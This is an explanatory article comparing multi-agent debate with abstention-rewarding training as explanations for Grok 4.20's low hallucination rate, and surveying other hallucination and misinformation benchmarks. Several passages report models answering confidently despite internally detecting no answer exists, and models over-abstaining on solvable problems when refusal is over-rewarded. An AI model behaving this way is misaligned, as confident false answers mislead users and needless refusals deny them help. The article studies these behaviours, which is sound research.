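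xAI's silence about distillation is only weak evidence against it, because the company has generally disclosed little about training. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, an assessment from December 2025, it scored zero on a question about which data from its own products it used to build its models. The article on Grok 4 likewise lists that model's training methods and datasets as undisclosed.

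If xAI said it had trained the reasoning variant on the output of agent teams, that would confirm distillation but not show that it caused the record-low hallucination rate. Running the multi-agent variant on AA-Omniscience wouldn't show this either. If the team did no better than the single model, the agents might not help on this test, or the single model might already have gained their benefit through distillation.

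Only xAI could run a convincing test. It could take two copies of the model from before the last stage of training, then train one on answers from a single agent and the other on answers from a team of agents. Both sets of answers would need the same share of "I don't know" replies, because the second copy might otherwise hallucinate less only from having seen more examples of abstaining. If the copy trained on the team's answers then made fewer errors while answering the same number of questions, the improvement would be due to the use of multiple agents.

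## Experiments on two explanations: more agents, or training to abstain

Only xAI can run that test on Grok, but researchers have studied both explanations in other models. When several copies of a model debate or vote, they usually get a few more questions right. Training a single model to abstain makes it give far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Grok 4.20's results look more like those of a model trained to abstain.

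### How debate and voting work

The idea that a team of agents might hallucinate less dates back to at least 2023. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, published that year, Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a language model discuss their answers. They reported that debate beat a single model on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, and that the copies were less likely to settle on false facts that the model was unsure about.

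A typical debate goes like this:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer.
3. The agents repeat this exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

In majority voting, the agents answer separately, without discussion, and the most common answer becomes the final one. A single model can do this by answering the same question several times, because its choice of words is partly random. xAI's multi-agent system is closer to debate, except that a leader agent writes the final answer.

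*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much the discussion adds. Teams of five copies of a small model answered seven sets of questions, and the paper compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made a similar comparison with 23 models. Three copies debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the paper compared each debate with a vote on nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows average accuracy.

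| Study | Model | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Both methods beat a single answer, but debate did no better than voting alone. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because the agents had to keep rereading each other's replies.

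For Qwen, the gap between debate and voting comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where debate got 76% right and voting 99%. On the other six question sets, the two methods were within half a point of each other. For Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead without the arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of debate in which an agent treats each answer it reads as evidence for that answer. If every agent has a 60% chance of being right, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, and its own chance stays at 60%. Discussion can move one agent towards the truth or away from it, but it doesn't change the average. A majority vote among five independent agents choosing between two possible answers raises the chance of being right to 68%. The model is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that agents only count answers and can't recognise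 a better argument.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give. If each of the five agents has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Many AA-Omniscience questions are about facts that a model never learned, and a vote among its copies can't supply them.

### Comparisons with equal computation

A team of agents does more work than a model that answers once, so it should do better even if the teamwork is useless. Early studies often ignored this. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five published debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. Each method clearly beat a single model told to think step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o-mini got 80.7% right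 by thinking step by step, 82.1% by voting on several such answers, and 74.7% with the debate method of Du and colleagues.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent team, giving each the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless it had too much trouble using the material in its prompt.

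*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the published results of nine studies. The results included 123 comparisons in which a team of agents had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so the proportion might be lower across the whole field.

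### When agents correct one another

Debate does fix some mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. When most agents started out wrong, debate overturned the majority 42.9% of the time if the agents were copies of one model and 63.7% if they were different models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

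In the test closest to measuring hallucination, models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. Of the claims that judges could check, 54.6% were right when one model wrote alone and 55.6% after a debate, a gain of only one percentage point. The figure was 64.6% across nine biographies written independently, partly because of how the researchers pooled them.

Discussion helps more when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same information, their conversation can't add any information about the right answer. Copies of Grok learned the same facts in training, and in a closed-book test they can't look anything up. One copy may recall a fact that another misses, but a vote without discussion would also benefit from that. Agents with web access could read different pages and compare them, so a team might reduce errors in xAI's research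 product without helping much on AA-Omniscience.

Debate can also lead copies of a model to agree on a wrong answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate hard multiple-choice questions. All five gave the same wrong answer on 2.4% of the questions when they answered independently, and on 16.4% after debate. Debate was about as accurate as voting, but agreement became a much weaker sign that an answer was right. Calibration error was 0.079 for independent answers and 0.271 after debate. In xAI's own test, Grok 4.20's calibration error was also higher in multi-agent mode than with a single agent.

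A leader agent would also find it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones by the agents' stated confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. By the last round, average confidence was 89 for wrong answers and 93 for right ones.

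Giving the agents different roles, as press accounts say xAI does with Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, doesn't necessarily solve this. When Ferreira and colleagues gave each copy a persona, average accuracy after debate fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Their personas were deliberately strange, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and stronger models lost less accuracy, so a sensible division of labour in a large model like Grok could work better.

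### Four agents and one false answer

Suppose four agents each have a 30% chance of wrongly saying that the Arkansas farm was in Polk County. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four say so is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%, so a leader that accepts unanimous answers would rarely give the wrong county. If their errors are fully correlated, all four say "Polk County" whenever one of them does, so the chance is still 30% and the three extra agents add no protection.

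Copies of one model lie between these extremes. They have the same weights, so they share the same facts and mistakes, and their answers differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. If training made Polk County by far the model's most likely answer for where the farm was, nearly every copy will give that answer. If no county is much more likely than the others, the copies will probably name different ones.

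For example, suppose each copy gives a particular false answer 90% of the time on one question in five, and 15% of the time on the rest. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all four copies give the false answer is now 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.15⁴, or about 13%. Almost all of that comes from the questions on which each copy gives the false answer 90% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a general formula. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors and k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that four agents all give the false answer is:

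0.3 × (0.3k + 1)/(k + 1) × (0.3k + 2)/(k + 2) × (0.3k + 3)/(k + 3)

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all four give the same false answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 30% |

Even a modest correlation between agents' errors makes a team much less useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and found that together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches a standard formula, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By the same formula, four agents with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

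Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

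These legal questions were multiple choice, which makes wrong answers more likely to match. Liu found that all the models in a panel agreed on the same wrong answer in 14% of cases on a test with up to ten options per question. This never happened on problems from a mathematics competition, where the answer could be any of a wide range of numbers. AA-Omniscience also lets models answer freely. Copies of Grok that don't know a name or a date may well give different ones, so disagreement could be a useful sign on this test that an answer is wrong.

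### Teams that can abstain

Most of these studies measured only accuracy, but a few looked at abstention. The results depend on how the system combines several replies into one.

The best evidence for the multi-agent explanation comes from a voting experiment. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer factual questions many times and took the most common reply, which could be "I don't know". As the number of replies increased, the vote produced fewer wrong answers and more right answers and abstentions. More copies of a model can therefore reduce hallucination without lowering accuracy, even if the copies don't communicate.

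A system could also abstain whenever no answer wins a majority, but independent copies would nearly always reach one. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), copies that answered separately lacked a majority on none of the questions in one dataset and 6% of those in a harder one. After debate, these shares rose to about 15% and 14%. Debate reduced agreement here but increased it among Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's agents, so its effect on abstention probably depends on the details of the set-up.

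A stricter rule is to abstain if any agent has doubts. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) compares other methods with a system in which three agents assess the question separately and a chair abstains if any of them expresses doubt or disagrees. This rule should prevent many wrong answers but also some right ones. If each of four independent agents has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, all four give it only 2.6% of the time. The check that Kalai and colleagues ran on Grok 4 made it abstain when two of its answers disagreed, which lowered its accuracy in the same way.

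Discussion can also turn abstentions back into answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tracked agents that replied "UNKNOWN" during debates on ethics questions. In the next round, 52% of them gave a definite answer. Many of the "UNKNOWN" replies were blank, so not all of them were admissions of ignorance. The 52% figure also doesn't show how many of the new answers were right.

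### How a reward can favour "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a grader scores each reply, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, a common version of this that compares each reply's score with the average for the same question.

Suppose a model replies twice to a question it can't answer, once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know". If a right answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, both replies score −1, so training doesn't favor the honest one. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The two replies then average −0.5. "I don't know" scores above that average, so training makes it more likely.

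The same reward discourages needless abstention. If the model gives two right answers to an easier question and one "I don't know", the average reward is about 0.67. The abstention scores below that average, so it becomes less likely. Over many questions, the model can learn to answer what it knows and decline the rest. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% confident. The Omniscience Index has the same threshold.

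Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward accurate confidence instead. Their model gives an answer and states how likely that answer is to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward as C − (q − C)², where q is the stated confidence and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one given with 20% confidence earns −0.04. The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

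Damani and colleagues found that this method greatly improved the model's calibration while keeping its accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The method doesn't reward abstaining, but a developer could tell the trained model to abstain when its confidence is low. A similar reward could produce the large drop in calibration error that xAI reports between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20.

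### Accuracy before and after training

Wei and colleagues trained two small models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the averages for closed-book answers. The researchers' "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, so the last two columns are recalculated to match the definitions used for Grok.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Error share |
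|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward for right answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% | 71% |
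| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% | 41% |

Changing the reward was enough to make models that almost never abstained do so about half the time or more. TruthRL lowered accuracy by one point for Llama and four for Qwen compared with the untrained models, and by about six and ten points compared with the models rewarded only for right answers.

The error share also fell by a third or more, so the models must have become better at choosing which questions to answer.

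A developer can also adjust the result with a single number. When the models had documents to consult, Wei and colleagues tried three different rewards for abstaining. The results for Llama on the first set of questions were:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

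By Artificial Analysis's formula, the hallucination rate falls from 64% in the first row to 32% in the last. Most of the drop from the first row to the second came with almost no loss of accuracy, but the second step lowered accuracy by six points.

Training on examples worked less well than training with rewards. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to reply "I don't know" if none was right. Llama's closed-book accuracy fell from 32.1% to 19.9%, and it still got 33.5% of the questions wrong. This method resembles the idea that xAI trained a single model on the output of a team, because it uses many attempts by one model to choose which questions that model should decline. The poor result makes that idea a little less plausible, though xAI could have used better examples or combined them with rewards.

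Too much reward for abstaining can make a model abstain from problems it could solve. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model that got about 70% of school maths problems right when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3. The model kept answering as long as answering earned more on average. When the reward for abstaining was too high by comparison, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of new problems, although it could have solved far more.

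Training can also make models that search the web decline too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for declining led one such model to decline 99.9% of the questions. Grok 4.20 still answered a good share of the AA-Omniscience questions, so xAI avoided that extreme.

### Reasoning usually makes models abstain less

The 22% rate belongs to the reasoning variant of Grok 4.20, but experiments on other models suggest that reasoning makes models less likely to notice what they don't know. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average.

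More thinking time did little to improve abstention. Raising one model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but on two sets of maths problems its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to report it.

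The likely cause is the reward used in training. Developers usually train reasoning models on maths and programming problems, where only a correct answer is rewarded. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a series of models saved at different stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. Reasoning itself does not require this fall, and a developer can change the reward.

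These results are limited evidence about Grok because many of the test questions lacked a necessary detail or contained a false assumption, while the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers but cover obscure facts. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results make it unlikely that xAI got a low hallucination rate just by letting Grok think for longer. xAI probably had to train the model to abstain when it was uncertain.

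### How much the prompt can do

An instruction alone can make models abstain much more often. Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt that described when a model shouldn't answer, and both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with few extra mistakes. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small, 50-item test in which an instruction to abstain reduced hallucinations to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated 6% of the time.

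The effect also works in reverse, as Kalai and colleagues found when they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess.

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instruction, so the prompt alone can't explain why Grok 4.20 beat the others. But models respond to it differently. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, models that could say "I don't know" did so on only about 15% of the questions before training, but on half or more after it.

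### Which explanation fits Grok 4.20

The experiments suggest a different pattern for each method:

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Needs several replies when answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate or majority vote | Slightly more | Somewhat fewer | Yes |
| Abstaining when replies disagree | Fewer | Many fewer | Yes |
| Training one model to abstain | Slightly fewer | Many fewer | No |

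Between Grok 4 and the April version of Grok 4.20, the number of right answers fell, and the number of wrong answers fell much further. Ordinary debate or voting among agents would probably have raised the number of right answers. A team that abstains when its members disagree could have lowered both numbers, but Artificial Analysis almost certainly tested the single model. Training the model to abstain fits the scores and doesn't require a team.

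Training to abstain doesn't perfectly fit Grok's results. When Wei and colleagues replaced a reward for right answers with TruthRL, right answers made up about one in eight of the answers Llama stopped giving and about one in seven for Qwen. For Grok, the share was almost one in three. Grok 4.20 may have less factual knowledge than Grok 4, or xAI may have made it abstain more readily than the two small models.

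Single models with equal knowledge can also differ widely in how readily they abstain. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their knowledge of people, places and things. Both gave a correct description 38.8% of the time, but Llama was wrong on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their hallucination rates would be 49% and 96%. That gap is about as large as the one between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, though neither Llama nor Gemma used a team of agents.

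These experiments cannot prove what xAI did. Most of the debate experiments used small models that had only been prompted to work together, while xAI may have trained its agents to do so. Its leader agent may also handle disagreement better than a vote does. A large, well-trained team could perform better than these experiments suggest, and a single model could then have learned from it.

Kalai and colleagues found with Grok 4 that different methods can also lead to nearly the same score, so Grok 4.20's 22% hallucination rate isn't enough to determine which method xAI used.

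## Other tests of Grok 4.20 and its behaviour in use

If Grok 4.20 has become generally better at recognising its limits, it should also do well on other hallucination tests. Few of them include the model, and the results are mixed. Grok 4.20 rejected nonsense questions more often than any tested model from OpenAI or Google, but much less often than the best Claude model. On a benchmark of writing tasks, its reasoning variant did slightly worse than an older Grok model, and its non-reasoning variant did much worse.

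Another closed-book test of factual recall, such as SimpleQA, would be the most direct check on the March record. Grok 4.20 appears to have no public SimpleQA score, although Kalai and colleagues used the test on Grok 4.

### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests whether a model notices that a question makes no sense. Its second version has 100 questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms and look legitimate but have no meaningful answer. A model passes if it says that the question is incoherent and declines to engage with it, gets a middle grade if it raises some doubts but still goes along with the question, and fails if it answers confidently.

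Arena, the site that ranks models by users' votes, published pass rates for 88 configurations, including these:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |

Arena doesn't say whether the single agent was the reasoning variant, which set the AA-Omniscience record, or whether either version of Grok could search the web.

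The multi-agent variant's 11-point lead is the best public evidence that a team of agents reduces any kind of hallucination in Grok, but it isn't conclusive. If the two sets of replies were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points. Both variants were given the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller, and anyone could calculate it from the replies Gostev has published. The single agent, however, did better on xAI's own calibration test.

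A team could plausibly help more here than on AA-Omniscience. An agent that spots the flaw in a question can explain it to the others, but it can't tell them a fact it never learned, such as which county the Arkansas farm was in. Longer thinking doesn't seem to help in the same way. Arena found that extra reasoning tokens didn't reliably improve the pass rate and lowered it in several model families, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found with unanswerable questions.

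Three models grade the replies, and they agree about 80% of the time. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also has the highest score. Using Claude as a grader might raise its own score a little, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between the two versions of Grok.

Ashita Orbis's blog post *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* objects that the test measures refusal rather than detection. It reports that in about 6% of the failed replies, the model visibly noticed the problem but tried to help anyway. The objection is fair but makes little difference to Grok's score. The single agent scored 56%, and even if its other 44 replies were all outright failures, counting 6% of them as detections would add fewer than three points.

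### Invented errors in a story

NC Bench scores models on tasks such as creative writing and text editing. One of its categories is hallucination, where a higher score is better. NC Bench lists these scores for xAI's models:

| Model | Hallucination score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.02% |
| Grok 4.20 (Beta, Reasoning) | 96.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 91.09% |
| Grok 4 | 89.45% |
| Grok 4.20 (Beta), without reasoning | 78.28% |

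The comparison doesn't list the tasks behind these scores, but one published run shows what can count as hallucination on this benchmark. In March 2026, NC Bench (2026) tested the non-reasoning variant of Grok 4.20 as a continuity editor. The model received a passage of about 524 words and a "story bible", an 11-entry list of facts about the fictional world, and had to report every contradiction between them. It was a trick question, because there were none. Grok scored 50% for its verdict and 20% for not inventing contradictions, for an overall score of 35%.

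This task requires no outside knowledge, and a model fails it by seeing a problem that isn't there. If the other tasks in the category are similar, the category measures a different ability from AA-Omniscience, so Grok 4.20's lower score than Grok 4.1 Fast doesn't conflict with its AA-Omniscience record. The gap is less than three points and could be noise if the category has few tasks.

The non-reasoning variant came last among the five xAI models, 18 points behind the reasoning variant, although xAI put its slogan about hallucination on the non-reasoning variant's page. Its result of 78.28% and the similar 78% non-hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience come from different tests and different variants.

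### Summaries of a supplied document

Many businesses use language models to summarise documents or answer questions about them. The main risk then is that the model adds something the document doesn't contain. Vectara, a company that sells tools for this kind of work, measures the risk with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives an article and must summarise it using only the information there.
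2. Vectara's detection model compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. Articles that the model declines to summarise don't count.

Vectara published its first results from this set of articles in late 2025, before Grok 4.20 came out. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all had hallucination rates above 10%. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Grok 4.20 may have improved on Grok 4 on this test, but its AA-Omniscience score can't show that.

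The same statement can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model summarising an article about the Arkansas farm case might add from memory that the farm was in Faulkner County. That would be a correct answer on AA-Omniscience. But if the article doesn't name the county, adding it would break the instructions in Vectara's test, and the detection model should count it against the summary.

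### News questions with live search

The Grok chatbot can usually search the web. A model with search may not have to rely on its memory, but it can miss the right page, use a false one, or use a true one that answers a different question.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes an audit of six chatbots with live search. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers asked each chatbot 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six languages or regions. The audit tested Grok 4, although xAI launched the Grok 4.20 beta partway through. Grok 4 got 95.0% right, just behind Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. When the researchers asked for free-text answers in a separate check, accuracy across the chatbots fell by 16 to 17 points.

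Most of the errors began with the search. In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers from all six chatbots, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it used a source about something slightly different. One question was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and took its answer of 10% from there. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer.

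Being willing to abstain would help with this kind of error only if the model noticed that its source didn't match the question, and a closed-book test can't measure whether it would notice.

Suzgun and Zou also changed one detail in some questions to make the premise false. They used four days of questions about the United States and Canada, so there were at most 100 items. The table shows how often three of the chatbots pointed out the false detail and how often their final answer was right:

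| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Grok 4 flagged the fewest false details of the three but gave the most correct answers, while GPT-5 answered only 19% of these questions correctly. Grok 4's search often found the true facts even when the model failed to detect the false premise. The paper on the audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), concludes that detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are partly independent abilities.

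Grok 4 may also have had better access to the BBC, an advantage unrelated to reliability. Every question came from a BBC article, so a chatbot that could read the BBC was more likely to find the answer. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its replies. The next-highest chatbot cited it in 6.9%, and three others almost never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened AI companies with legal action. Suzgun and Zou suggest that Grok may have collected pages more aggressively.

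### False claims already in circulation

Search also exposes a model to deliberate deception. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the Pravda Network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. A model that searches for one of these claims may find many pages that seem to confirm each other but all repeat the same falsehood. Four agents that each read a different page would be little better protected than one, because the pages would share the same error.

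NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots did so more than 28% of the time on average in January 2026. Grok was one of them, but NewsGuard doesn't state which version it tested, and Grok 4.20 wasn't yet public. The audit used only ten false claims, and the averages can change sharply from month to month. The share of failed replies fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, which may reflect the claims used in July as much as any improvement in the chatbots.

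Some of NewsGuard's prompts also test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, which is a separate matter from hallucination. The prompts imitate three kinds of user: an innocent one, one who asks leading questions to support a belief, and one who wants to produce propaganda. A chatbot that writes a false article for the third user has failed to refuse a harmful request, but it may still be able to identify the claim as false.

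NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later experiment in which no questions were posed as a propagandist would ask them. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, including Grok. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left a false narrative entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search engine results did.

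NPR doesn't give Grok's version either. xAI released Grok 4.3 in April and Grok 4.5 in July, so the chatbot may well have been running a newer model than Grok 4.20. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That is fair, but rarity doesn't make the errors less serious when they occur.

The quality of the available sources seems to matter a great deal. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack that found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

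Citations don't guarantee accuracy. In another study that NPR describes, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. No comparable figure for Grok 4.20 seems to be public.

Screenshots of individual false statements by Grok are weaker evidence than any of these audits, because they often don't identify the version and can't show how many similar questions Grok answered correctly.

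### Where abstaining helps

A model that readily says "I don't know" does well on AA-Omniscience, but the same reply earns much less on the other tests:

| Failure | Test | Effect of replying "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact | AA-Omniscience | Lowers the hallucination rate |
| Misreporting a document | Vectara | Leaves the article out of the hallucination rate, but lowers the share of articles summarised |
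| Seeing an error that isn't there | NC Bench's continuity task | Probably earns little, because the right answer is that there are no errors |
| Accepting a nonsense question | BullshitBench | Passes only if the model also says that the question makes no sense |
| Repeating a false claim | NewsGuard | Counts as a failure |

NewsGuard's scoring rule contrasts most clearly with that of AA-Omniscience. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* gives the reply "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as an example of a failure, but AA-Omniscience would count it as an abstention.

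In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots on average debunked false claims 75% of the time, repeated them 20% of the time and gave no real answer 5% of the time. NewsGuard counts both repeated claims and non-answers as failures, for a fail rate of 25%. Under Artificial Analysis's formula, the hallucination rate would be 20 / 25, or 80%. If the chatbots had declined to answer instead of repeating false claims, the hallucination rate would fall to zero, but NewsGuard's fail rate would stay at 25%.

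Each rule suits a different kind of question. If someone asks which county a farm was in, "I don't know" does no harm. But NPR asked in one question why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" would leave the user believing that Ukraine was responsible.

Training that rewards abstention on factual questions could produce a record-low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience without much improvement on the other tests. Grok 4.20's mixed results are consistent with that, but they come from too few tests to confirm it.
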